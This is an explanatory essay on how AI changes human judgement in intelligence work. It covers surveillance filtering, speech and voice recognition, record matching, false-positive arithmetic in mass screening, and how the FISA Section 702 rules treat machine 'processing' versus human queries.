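# AI and human judgement in national security, from surveillance to analysis and disinformation

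## What does human judgement do in security work?

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats, work out what it means, and pass their findings to the ministers, commanders and police who act on them. They first used artificial intelligence (AI) to sort what they had collected. They now also use it to translate, summarise, draft assessments, suggest people to detain or strike, and produce or detect propaganda. People used to do all of this, and legislators had those people in mind when writing many of the rules that restrain security agencies.

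Human judgement in security work means that a person weighs evidence and purpose before a decision, with the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. Much office work doesn't involve this kind of judgement. A clerk who stamps every form he receives, for example, takes part in decisions without weighing the evidence for them.

People delegated judgement to others long before computers existed. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making". A minister cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings, so an intelligence service listens and interprets for her. When the service gives part of that work to software, it passes on a job that decision-makers had already delegated to it.

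### The intelligence cycle

Agencies describe their work as an intelligence cycle of setting questions, collecting information, processing it, analysing it and delivering the result to decision-makers. CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists these five steps. *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's public account of its eighteen organisations, adds evaluation as a sixth, which it describes as continuous.

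Each step involves judgement. In planning, policymakers set priorities and the agencies use these to choose whom to watch. Collection brings in raw intelligence, meaning intercepts, images and reports that nobody has yet evaluated. During processing, people decode and translate this material, and somebody has to choose what to read. Analysts decide what the material means and how sure to be. They then write finished intelligence, an evaluated assessment for decision-makers, who decide what to do. Somebody also decides what to tell the public, a step that the official diagrams leave out.

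Analysts need judgement because the evidence rarely settles the question. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, describes the material as incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory, and quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption and consider other explanations. They must also distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the directive gives each permitted phrase a range, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". Confidence concerns the basis for the estimate, such as the amount and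 quality of the evidence. An analyst can therefore think an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that view. The directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

Real intelligence work is messier than the cycle. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners, argues for replacing the cycle altogether, partly because collectors are already doing analysis when they decide which information to believe, long before an analyst sees anything.

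### One message, with people at every step

Suppose a shipping clerk in a foreign port texts a farmer across the border. The fertiliser is on Thursday's boat; tell your uncle to keep the dock clear; don't ring me. In the clerk's dialect, the words for "keep the dock clear" can also mean "keep clear of the dock". (The message is invented, and so is everything that happens to it.)

A government asks its intelligence service about arms smuggling through a port. An officer proposes watching a clerk because his name has appeared in two earlier reports. Her supervisor asks whether both reports came from the same informant. They did not, so he agrees, and the service begins intercepting the clerk's texts. A linguist working through a few hundred messages stops at one because the clerk normally tells everybody to ring him. She translates it and notes that a phrase about the dock is either an instruction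 about unloading or a warning.

An analyst reads her note. Fertiliser can be used to make bombs, but it is planting season, so it could also be meant for fields. The ship's manifest lists no fertiliser. He considers whether it is meant for weapons, is being smuggled to avoid import duty, or was left off the manifest through a clerical error. He writes that the boat is likely carrying undeclared cargo, with a roughly even chance that the cargo is for weapons. In a separate sentence, he says his confidence is low because nearly all of the assessment depends on one text.

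The minister's adviser reads this, decides against arresting anyone and asks the port authorities to inspect the boat. A press officer wants to announce the inspection, but the service persuades her not to because the clerk would then realise that somebody is reading his texts. The inspectors find fertiliser and untaxed cigarettes, and the analyst corrects the file.

Nobody in this story is especially clever, but each person had room to stop and look something up, and each could have said no.

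### The same message, with AI at most steps

The second version needs some definitions. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text and can summarise, translate, answer questions and write. An AI agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps with little instruction in between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any compound software that contains an AI model and takes actions in its environment. A decision-support system ranks, recommends or predicts, but leaves the formal decision to a person.

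The government asks the same question about the port. The numbers in brackets mark the points at which a person no longer decides.

This time software ranks everyone in regular contact with the port by their calling patterns, and the clerk comes thirty-first. An officer approves surveillance of the top fifty people as a group, so nobody has decided to watch the clerk in particular (1).

An LLM translates every intercepted text and scores it for relevance, and the linguists see only texts that score above a threshold. If the clerk's message scores too low, no one reads it, though no person decided to leave it unread (2). If it just clears the threshold, a linguist sees a fluent translation in which the ambiguous phrase is a warning to stay away from the dock. No note mentions the other meaning, so the linguist is not shown that there is a choice to make (3).

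An AI agent gathers the clerk's other messages and the manifest, and drafts an assessment that the boat is likely carrying weapons material. The analyst, who has eleven other drafts to clear that morning, corrects the format and tightens a sentence. The interpretation of the message (4) and the level of confidence (5) both came from the agent's draft, and no person has checked whether the odds are really above 55 per cent, as the word "likely" implies.

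A decision-support system recommends detaining the clerk. The minister's adviser sees the recommendation and a one-paragraph summary, and approves it within a minute (6). An LLM writes a press statement about a foiled weapons shipment, and the press officer approves it (7).

Four people have signed something in this case, so when the cigarettes turn up, the service can go back and find out what went wrong. But no event ever prompts it to look at the texts that fell below the threshold.

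This comparison shows only where the decisions are made. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence about accuracy. A tired linguist can miss a double meaning that a good model would flag, and the second service could have asked its LLM to list alternative translations.

### Five degrees of delegation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which others have since adapted. Five levels are enough for security work.

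| Degree | What the machine does | What remains for the person | The text from the port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assists | Performs a task on request | Choosing the task and judging the result | A linguist asks an LLM for a second translation |
| Filters | Selects the material that people see | Judging whatever gets through | Linguists read only the texts above a threshold |
| Recommends | Proposes a conclusion or an action | Accepting or rejecting it | The adviser rules on a proposal to detain the clerk |
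| Acts unless stopped | Starts the action after a delay | A veto, while the delay lasts | The clerk's name goes on a watchlist in an hour unless an officer objects |
| Acts alone | Acts without asking | Learning of it afterwards, if at all | The name goes on the watchlist at once |

The roboticist Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, has a similar scale for attacks, with five levels in decreasing order of human control: a person deliberates about a target, picks from the program's list, must approve the program's choice, has limited time to veto it, or is not involved. Feng and co-authors sort AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Sharkey's approval level requires a person to approve every attack, but the approver in Feng's scheme, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises it,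 is consulted only when the agent needs approval in specified risk scenarios. A statement that a human approves an AI system's actions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which actions require approval and who chose them.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. If they are right, someone at the agency or its supplier chooses the agency's row in the table, and better models do not by themselves move it down.

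In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects that ladders of this kind make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when good design can increase both. His examples include surgical robots, which let surgeons make finer incisions than they could by hand. Earlier, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) had split automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting) and warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. These objections apply to giving a whole system one degree, but much less to a ladder that describes one decision at a time. In the second version of the port story, for example, the software only recommended the detention but discarded texts on its own.

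### How a filter displaces judgement

When a machine filters texts, it makes the final decision on every text it screens out. Its role is modest only for the texts it lets through, so filtering can matter more than its place in the table, just one row below assistance, suggests.

Suppose a service intercepts 10,000 texts a day, of which 20 matter. Its filter passes 200 texts to the linguists, including 15 of the 20. Even if the linguists judge all 200 correctly, the service will miss a quarter of the texts that matter, because the linguists never see them.

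This can happen even with simple software. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, but a simple component can be autonomous within one narrow task. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their account, a system with few tools has less agency. They give the example of a system that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. A relevance filter is much like this system, since it can do very little but runs unsupervised.

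Filtering also affects the material that people do see. Sharkey describes a man firing a rifle who looks like a hostile target until a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. A commander who sees only the cropped picture can still get it wrong, however long he deliberates. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) likewise argues that generative AI now affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, well before they reach a conclusion, and that the analyst is turning from the sole interpreter of the evidence into an arbiter of machine output. Her article reports no measurements of analysts at work, but the mechanism is plausible.

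A good reply to all this is that people always filtered. With 10,000 texts and a handful of linguists, most texts went unread before AI too, and keywords, habit or luck determined which ones. A decent filter may well do better. The Cipher Brief practitioners add that software can record where each item came from and what each analyst decided about it, which preserves more of the reasoning than a finished report does. They admit they have not yet shown this over a long track record. They also leave the judgement itself to people, arguing that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion. The reply seems right but incomplete. It works best where people set the filter's criteria and regularly read a sample of what it discards.

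### Nominal approval

The person at the end of such a process may make the decision or may give only nominal approval, which is a sign-off by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. The minister's adviser in the second story had full authority to refuse, but with only a minute and a paragraph to read, she had no basis for refusing. A junior officer might have the whole file and all afternoon to read it, but still be unable to overrule a score that his superiors trust.

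*Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes a military case in which an officer authorises a strike, the system logs her approval, and the human was in the loop "in name only". Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A logged approval cannot show whether an operator met that standard, because the log looks the same whether or not she did. Automation bias, or following a machine's advice when it is wrong, adds to the problem because even an operator with time to refuse may not think to do so.

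### Oversight before, during and after

Oversight of security work starts with warrants and approvals beforehand and continues with supervision during the work. Audits, courts and legislatures examine it afterwards.

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has eleven federal judges, provides oversight mainly before the work begins, as does the rule that the House intelligence committee must receive notice of covert action plans. During the work, supervisors and reviewers check drafts, and an ombuds office takes complaints from analysts who suspect bias or political pressure. Afterwards, inspectors general audit their agencies and report to Congress, whose committees hold regular reviews. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines counter-terrorism programmes. These stages overlap, since the same committee may hear of an operation both in advance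 and later.

In the port story, the supervisor who asked about the two informants provided a check in advance. The linguist's note gave the analyst's reviewers something to question during the work, and an inspector could later have asked any of these people for their reasons. When AI was used at most steps, the advance check covered fifty names at once, and a reviewer would have seen one translation with no sign that there had been another.

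### Why agencies want automation

The plainest reason for using AI is the volume of data. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021) that phones, internet access and commercial satellites had created more openly available data than US agencies could exploit without AI, and that rivals could exploit it too. Another reason is speed. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), by two CIA strategists and a retired colleague, says that the traditional intelligence cycle was never designed for today's flood of data or for demands for an immediate response. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

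Officials present the result as help for analysts. Zegart's brief already described augmenting people rather than replacing them. In an April 2026 speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software and disclosed in passing that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said the technology "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, stressed that humans would keep making the important decisions.

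Ellis also said, in the same sentence about thinking, that the AI would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, in which an analyst commits to one reading of the evidence and a degree of likelihood. A first draft can be useful, but it can also settle the reading and the likelihood before the analyst starts, as it did with the clerk's text. Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents. Grunspan and colleagues foresee a last phase in which people keep oversight and the final decision while AI autonomously finds and exploits openings to influence adversaries. In both forecasts, a person remains in charge of much more work than one person could read.

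## How does AI let agencies watch more people with fewer analysts?

For most of the history of wiretapping, a person had to listen to the recordings. A call in Pashto was useless to an agency until a Pashto speaker heard it, and agencies never had enough Pashto speakers, so they had to choose whose calls to listen to. AI has loosened that limit, first by turning speech into text that analysts can search, and more recently by connecting scattered records to a single person.

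### The shortage of linguists

Some of the best figures on the shortage are in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), a report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General on the FBI, the US domestic security agency. The FBI had 883 linguists in 2001 and 1,214 by April 2004. Over roughly the same period, the audio it collected in its main counterterrorism languages grew by 45 per cent and the text more than sixfold. Linguists had not reviewed 30 per cent of the nearly 1.7 million hours of counterterrorism and counterintelligence audio recorded since late 2001, or about 500,000 hours. The FBI also reported that no one was monitoring nearly 24 per cent of its current intercepts. These numbers are rough, since field offices compiled them by hand and the inspectors did not audit them. The FBI hired about one contract linguist for every 13 to 19 applicants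 it processed, and each linguist took about 13 months to clear.

Besides translating, the linguists decided which conversations to pass on to agents. People who suspect a wiretap talk in code, so a linguist had to notice when an odd remark meant something. The FBI had too few linguists, so managers chose which cases they would hear first. In its *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005), the FBI pointed out that none of the counterterrorism audio still waiting that March came from its highest-priority cases.

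Rationing also protected people whom nobody thought important. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, told The Intercept in 2015 that governments' limited resources had helped protect privacy for centuries, and that once surveillance became cheap, only legal protections would matter. Writing for CEPA, a think tank, Elly Rostoum imagines an NSA linguist fluent in all 22 Arabic dialects, whose time would be so valuable that the agency would save it for the most important targets. She argues that if software can handle every dialect at once, the cost of watching one more person approaches zero. That may be true of listening, but somebody still has to check what the software finds.

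The shortage of analysts was a crude safeguard because it limited how many people an agency could watch, but didn't ensure that the agency had good reasons for watching them. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the US Army used about 1,500 agents during the Vietnam War to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war campaigners.

### From speech to searchable text

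Speech recognition software cuts a recording into short slices and estimates which speech sound each slice contains. It then looks for the words that best fit both the sounds and the usual patterns of the language. Once the speech is text, analysts can search it for keywords or have software translate it. Optical character recognition similarly turns pictures of writing, such as a scanned fax, into text.

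The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, was using early versions of these tools two decades ago. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from internal newsletters that a former contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked in 2013. In 2006 an NSA newsletter described a system designed to index and tag a million "cuts", or segments of recorded speech, every day. The sequel, NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* (2006), announced work on a recogniser for more than 90 languages and on software that would rank intercepts based on what each analyst had picked before. It said the aim was for one analyst to sort through millions of cuts a day, and that collection could grow by "orders of magnitude without further stressing the analyst population".

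The tools took time to work this well. One analyst complained in 2006 that they crashed and were very slow. NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011) rated Spanish as the most accurate language for keyword search. Pashto and Farsi lacked training data, and noisy radio recordings seriously degraded the results. The software was therefore weaker in Pashto, a main language of Afghanistan, where the United States was then at war, than in Spanish, for which linguists are much easier to find. The newsletter reported successes but no error rates.

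Official claims have since become bolder. IARPA (2021), the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a four-year programme called MATERIAL. It aimed to let analysts search speech and text in languages such as Pashto, Swahili and Kazakh by typing a question in English, then read the relevant parts summarised in English. IARPA said the need for human translation was "substantially waning", but again published no error rates alongside the claim. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says the NSA has automatic speaker identification and translation in over 90 languages, but gives no source. The 2006 newsletter gave the same number for a speech-search tool that was still in development, so the figure is weak evidence about translation today.

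### Recognising a voice or a face

Speaker identification software recognizes people by how they sound, regardless of what they say. It measures features such as pitch and the effects of mouth shape and larynx length. It uses these to build a numerical model, often called a voiceprint, and compares it with models of known speakers. In *Technology that Identifies People by the Sound of Their Voices*, Cusmariu (2006), an NSA technical director, compared this to the skill of transcribers who had followed the same targets long enough to recognize their voices.

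The NSA has used software to identify people by voice since at least 2003, according to The Intercept (2018), which drew on the Snowden documents. When Iran's president visited New York in 2007, analysts targeted the phones of as many of his 143 delegates as they could. Software removed the silences, searched for keywords and found conversations involving the foreign minister. Later, when targets in Yemen began disguising their voices, the agency wrote a program to detect altered speech and found at least 80 examples in more than a million recordings. The account doesn't give the number of false alarms, so it's unclear how well the program worked. Voice identification is generally less accurate when the recordings being compared were made in different conditions.

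Agencies also use these tools beyond their first targets. In 2008 analysts at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, took a voice system set up for a network of senior figures in the Afghan drug trade and ran it "against a whole zip code" to look for more such figures.

Face recognition works in much the same way, but it measures faces instead of voices. Other vision software labels vehicles or buildings in pictures. The Pentagon's Project Maven applied such software to military imagery. The Cipher Brief's contributor says machines increasingly do video analysis that once took people a lot of time.

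### Matching records to one person

An agency may hold a phone's location history, a vehicle register and a collection of social media posts. Older software joins such records where they share an identifier, such as a phone number. Records without a shared identifier may still be matched using a few ordinary facts about a person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII* cites a finding that gender, birth date and ZIP code together single out 63 per cent of Americans. Two genders, about 29,000 birth dates over eighty years and some 30,000 ZIP codes make around 1.75 billion combinations for roughly 340 million people, so many people share their combination with no one else.

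LLMs can also identify people from what they write and how they write it. Just Security describes studies in which LLM agents linked pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of anonymized interviews. LLMs can read reports, transcripts and posts as they are, whereas older systems needed someone to sort the information into categories first.

Combining data sources makes it hard to lose track of a person. *Inside Israel’s AI targeting system* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an Israeli system that follows members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, using smartphones, traffic cameras, Wi-Fi signals, drones, government databases and social media. An AI specialist who had worked with defence firms told the newspaper that changing a SIM card would not have stopped the tracking.

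### Searching by meaning

Keyword search misses people who don't use the analyst's search terms. A language model can help by turning each passage of text into a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Engineers train the model so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software also turns the analyst's question into a vector and ranks the stored passages by how closely their vectors line up with it.

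A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. The answer is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has only two numbers. An analyst asks who is organising a protest, and the model turns the question into (3, 4). The text "bring the banners to the square at noon" becomes (4, 3), and "the boat is late" becomes (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the banner text scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the boat text scores (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. The banner text goes to the top of the list even though it does not contain the word "protest".

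An analyst who searches this way can start from a characteristic and get back names, without knowing whom she is looking for. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that this is a problem for rules written around searches for a named person. The ranking can also mislead the analyst, because similarity captures a text's subject better than its writer's attitude. A message refusing to bring any banners might score nearly as high as one offering to bring them.

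### Systems in use

Of the agencies whose work has been publicly reported, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has gone furthest towards building its own LLM. +972 Magazine reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025) that the unit was training a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations because existing models could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. One source said the training material contained 100 billion words. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

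Smaller language models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and picking out people who expressed anger at the occupation. This let commanders in the West Bank read intercepts without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. It also bypassed the linguists and anyone else who might have pointed out that a remark was a joke. Intelligence sources told the magazine that arrests had become much more frequent as a result. The army said only that it uses such tools through a rigorous process led by professionals. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with what the tools do.

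TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”*, relaying an investigation by the Guardian, +972 and Local Call, reported that by July 2025 Israel's military kept data equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio on Microsoft's servers. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100,000 people would need a year to listen to that much audio. Microsoft denied knowing about the call data and, according to Amnesty International, later ended some storage services for the military unit involved.

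American agencies disclose less. They had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025 under Section 702, the law that lets them collect foreigners' communications inside the United States without a warrant. Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* puts the NSA's staff at over 30,000, so there may be ten or so targets for every employee, and most employees are not analysts. In September 2026, twenty years after the newsletters, the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, still described volume as a problem. He said the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

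Agencies also buy records from commercial data brokers, who gather them from phone apps and other sources. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several military branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon already runs LLMs on such data, but it seems to want to. EPIC, a privacy group, cites a New York Times report that officials negotiating with the AI company Anthropic asked it to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing.

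US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used FALCON-SA, a platform from the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial records and find previously unknown connections among people and organisations. This is an older kind of record matching that doesn't need an LLM.

In the second half of the 2010s, police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, screened the whole population using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pooled data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and sent officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it treated using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked Chinese bulletin that recorded 24,412 people flagged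 in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, which was in practice internment.

### One hundred million people and a thousand threats

None of these agencies has published the figures needed to work out how often its flags are wrong, but invented figures can illustrate the calculation. Suppose an agency screens 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. Its software, which is more accurate than anyone has reason to expect, flags 99 per cent of the threats and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

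| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real threats | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| All | 100,989 | 99,899,011 | 100,000,000 |

About 99 of every 100 people the software flags are harmless. It misjudges only a small share of the people it screens, but it screens so many harmless people that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones. Screening still narrows the search, because about one in 100 of the people flagged is a threat, compared with one in 100,000 of the people screened.

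Analysts then have to check the list, which at ten minutes a name takes about 16,800 hours, or a year's work for about nine analysts. A large agency could manage that once. If it screens everyone again each day and gets a list of the same length, it needs about 2,100 analysts working eight-hour days, though somewhat fewer in practice because many names would recur. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Checking every name three times would take about 50,000 hours per list.

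The agency no longer needs analysts to do the listening, but it has too few to check the program's results. The obvious remedy is to automate the checking too. In theory, a second program with the same error rates would keep 980 of the real threats and only 100 of the innocent people, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's. Analysts could finish that list in 180 hours.

But the two programs' mistakes will probably be correlated, because both read the same messages. Both are likely to flag a farmer who texts his cousin about fertiliser and timers. If the second program clears only nine in ten of the people wrongly flagged, about 10,000 remain, and ten in eleven of the names that reach an analyst are still wrong. These are also the hardest cases, because each has been flagged twice. An LLM's estimate of its own certainty is little help in sorting them. Just Security cites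 a study in which five LLMs overestimated the probability that their answers were right by between 20 and 60 per cent.

The agency may also never learn its real error rates. When software flags someone who then does nothing, that person may have been harmless, or something may have stopped them. Just Security makes this point about predictions of violence in general. So an agency could not verify the 0.1 per cent in the example, even if a supplier promised it.

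### Unread warnings and unwanted readers

On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic, one of which included the words "tomorrow is zero hour". Its linguists translated them on 12 September. Neither message named a target or a place, so a prompt translation might have changed nothing. Still, machine translation could have given an analyst a rough English version on the day they were intercepted.

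The FBI's backlog is a stronger argument for automatic transcription, because even a mediocre transcript is better than a deleted recording. In three of the eight offices that inspectors tested, computers may have deleted recordings from al-Qaeda cases to free up space before any linguist had reviewed them. In April 2004, 36 per cent of the al-Qaeda recordings that field offices forwarded to the FBI's translation centre took more than 12 hours to arrive, although under FBI policy they should have been reviewed by then.

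Automation can also protect privacy. An analyst looking for one voice on a busy line used to have to listen to everyone on it, and speaker recognition can spare the other callers that intrusion. A 2010 NSA memo, quoted by The Intercept, praised the technology for making sure that "the speaker is a Chinese leader and not a guy from the doughnut shop". Timothy Edgar, a former civil liberties official in the US intelligence community, accepted that it could help in this way. The Intercept replied that software meant to find a voice on any phone gives an agency a reason to record every phone. The NSA's 2006 newsletter supports that objection, since it promoted the tools as a way to collect far more. The agency stores many more innocent calls, even though fewer people may listen to each one.

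How much work false flags add for analysts depends on whom the agency screens. The FBI's unheard recordings came from wiretaps that a court had authorised on particular targets, so reviewing them faster put nobody new under surveillance. If the software from the example screened 100,000 people whom investigators already had some reason to suspect, 500 of them real threats, it would flag 495 of the threats and about 100 others. Five in six flags would be right, and analysts could check the whole list in 100 hours. But the agency would miss any threat outside the group, which is the usual argument for screening everyone.

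When the agency screens everyone, it flags about 100,000 innocent people. Just Security reports that a flag in the United States can lead to consequences such as extra questioning at the border, a refused immigration benefit and a place on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. Analysts have little reason to clear people quickly, because they can expect more blame for dismissing a real threat than for acting on a mistaken flag. An analyst with ten minutes for each name and a hundred names for every real threat will often find it safest to leave the flag in place.

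## Do surveillance rules still apply when a machine reads first?

Analysts never see most of the messages that surveillance software reads, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a search when only a machine has read one. In the United States, that decision has fallen to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. In 2023 the court held that software may sort intercepted messages without anyone giving a reason, but that the rules on searches apply once the software shows something to a person or acts on it.

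The ruling concerns warrantless collection under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Most of the section's safeguards require a person to do something, such as decide that a target is foreign or write down the reason for a search. Congress let the section lapse in June 2026, but collection continues under a court approval that has not expired.

### From a target to a search

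Under the older part of FISA, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that the person it wants to watch is a foreign power or its agent. By the early 2000s, this rule was protecting foreigners who had never visited the United States, because their messages passed through American equipment. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to remove that protection. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, explains that under this section the court approves the agencies' procedures, and the agencies choose individual targets without its approval.

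Suppose the NSA wants to read the email of the shipping clerk from the port story. He uses an American email service, and his cousin in Ohio, a US citizen, writes to him about family and sometimes freight prices.

Its analyst must first decide, from everything she knows, that the clerk is abroad and is not a "US person", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. If she can't establish his status, she presumes he is foreign. She must also judge for herself, from particular facts, that he is likely to provide foreign intelligence. The officer in the automated version of the story, who approved fifty people as a group because of their calling patterns, would have struggled to meet this requirement. The NSA then takes the clerk's messages from the cables that carry internet traffic, or the FBI obtains them from his email company. The agencies must stop if they learn he is American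 or has entered the United States.

The agencies collect the cousin's emails along with his. They call this incidental collection, although it is foreseeable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2023 that the government acquires "a substantial amount" of Americans' communications this way, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). The NSA has refused to estimate how much.

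The minimisation rules limit what the agencies may do with the cousin's side of the conversation. The agencies must delete irrelevant information about Americans when they find it. In reports they normally replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence or it is evidence of a crime. The duty to delete only takes effect once somebody notices the email, so emails that nobody reviews stay in the database, generally for five years.

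The last step is the query, a search of messages that an agency has collected but not yet minimised. The statute defines it as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" such material, and the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* compares it to an internet search. Before searching, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad and record a factual justification. NSA lawyers must also approve in advance any term used to search for an American. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law and, with limited exceptions, barred the bureau from searching solely for evidence of a crime. An FBI agent who searches for the cousin's name must therefore give a reason, which an auditor can read later.

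Congress had reason to tighten the FBI's rules. Just Security reports that the surveillance court had found "persistent and widespread" violations, including searches for people arrested during protests and for political donors. Reviewers can look for such searches because the system records each search term.

### Where processing ends and a query begins

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures to say that "processing" is not querying. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) describes processing as making data intelligible or organising it, for example by labelling or indexing it, before an analyst searches it. The NSA's definition covers any action a machine starts in order to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the messages.

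Two kinds of action do not count as processing. The first presents information for a person to inspect. The second produces information without a person inspecting anything and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The statute contains no exemption for processing, so the court had to decide whether the NSA could write one. It approved the change on 11 April 2023. The court reasoned that Congress had defined a query by retrieval, and that everything from the search term to the result is a single action. The rules on queries exist to protect Americans from unreasonable intrusions, and in the court's view an intrusion happens only when information comes out of the system or the government uses it. It made no difference to the court whether a person or an algorithm inspected the data.

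The court applied the same reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically extracts smaller datasets from the whole collection. Analysts still need a proper query to access the smaller datasets, which are also less likely to contain Americans' information.

Suppose the cousin writes that the fertiliser supplier wants to be paid before Thursday. When her email arrives, software indexes it, turns it into a vector, labels it "payments" and "shipping", and scores it 0.8 for relevance to smuggling. All of this counts as processing, so the NSA needs no reason to do it to her email and may do the same to every message in the database.

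Now suppose the software sends an analyst the ten highest-scoring emails each morning, and the cousin's is fourth. The software has presented information for a person to inspect, so the query rules apply, and somebody needs a purpose and a written justification before the list goes out. The rules also apply if nobody reads the email and the software sends her name straight to a list of travellers for airport officers to question, because this is affirmative use. The court had worried about a case like this, in which an algorithm puts an American on an air-travel list with no person involved.

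The second exception stops an agency from escaping the rules by leaving people out altogether. But the line covers software that acts alone much better than software that filters. Nobody reads the email in eleventh place, so it triggers no rule. The score of 0.8 isn't covered either. An analyst has to justify asking for emails about smuggling, but nobody has to justify the machine's classification of the cousin's email as one of them, which a linguist making the same judgement could at least have explained in a note.

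### The CIA's tool

A year later the court considered a CIA system that mines and processes Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. Analysts have to opt in when they submit a query, and the system returns only information related to their search terms. Judge Anthony Trenga approved that year's certification, which authorises the Section 702 programme, on 4 April 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

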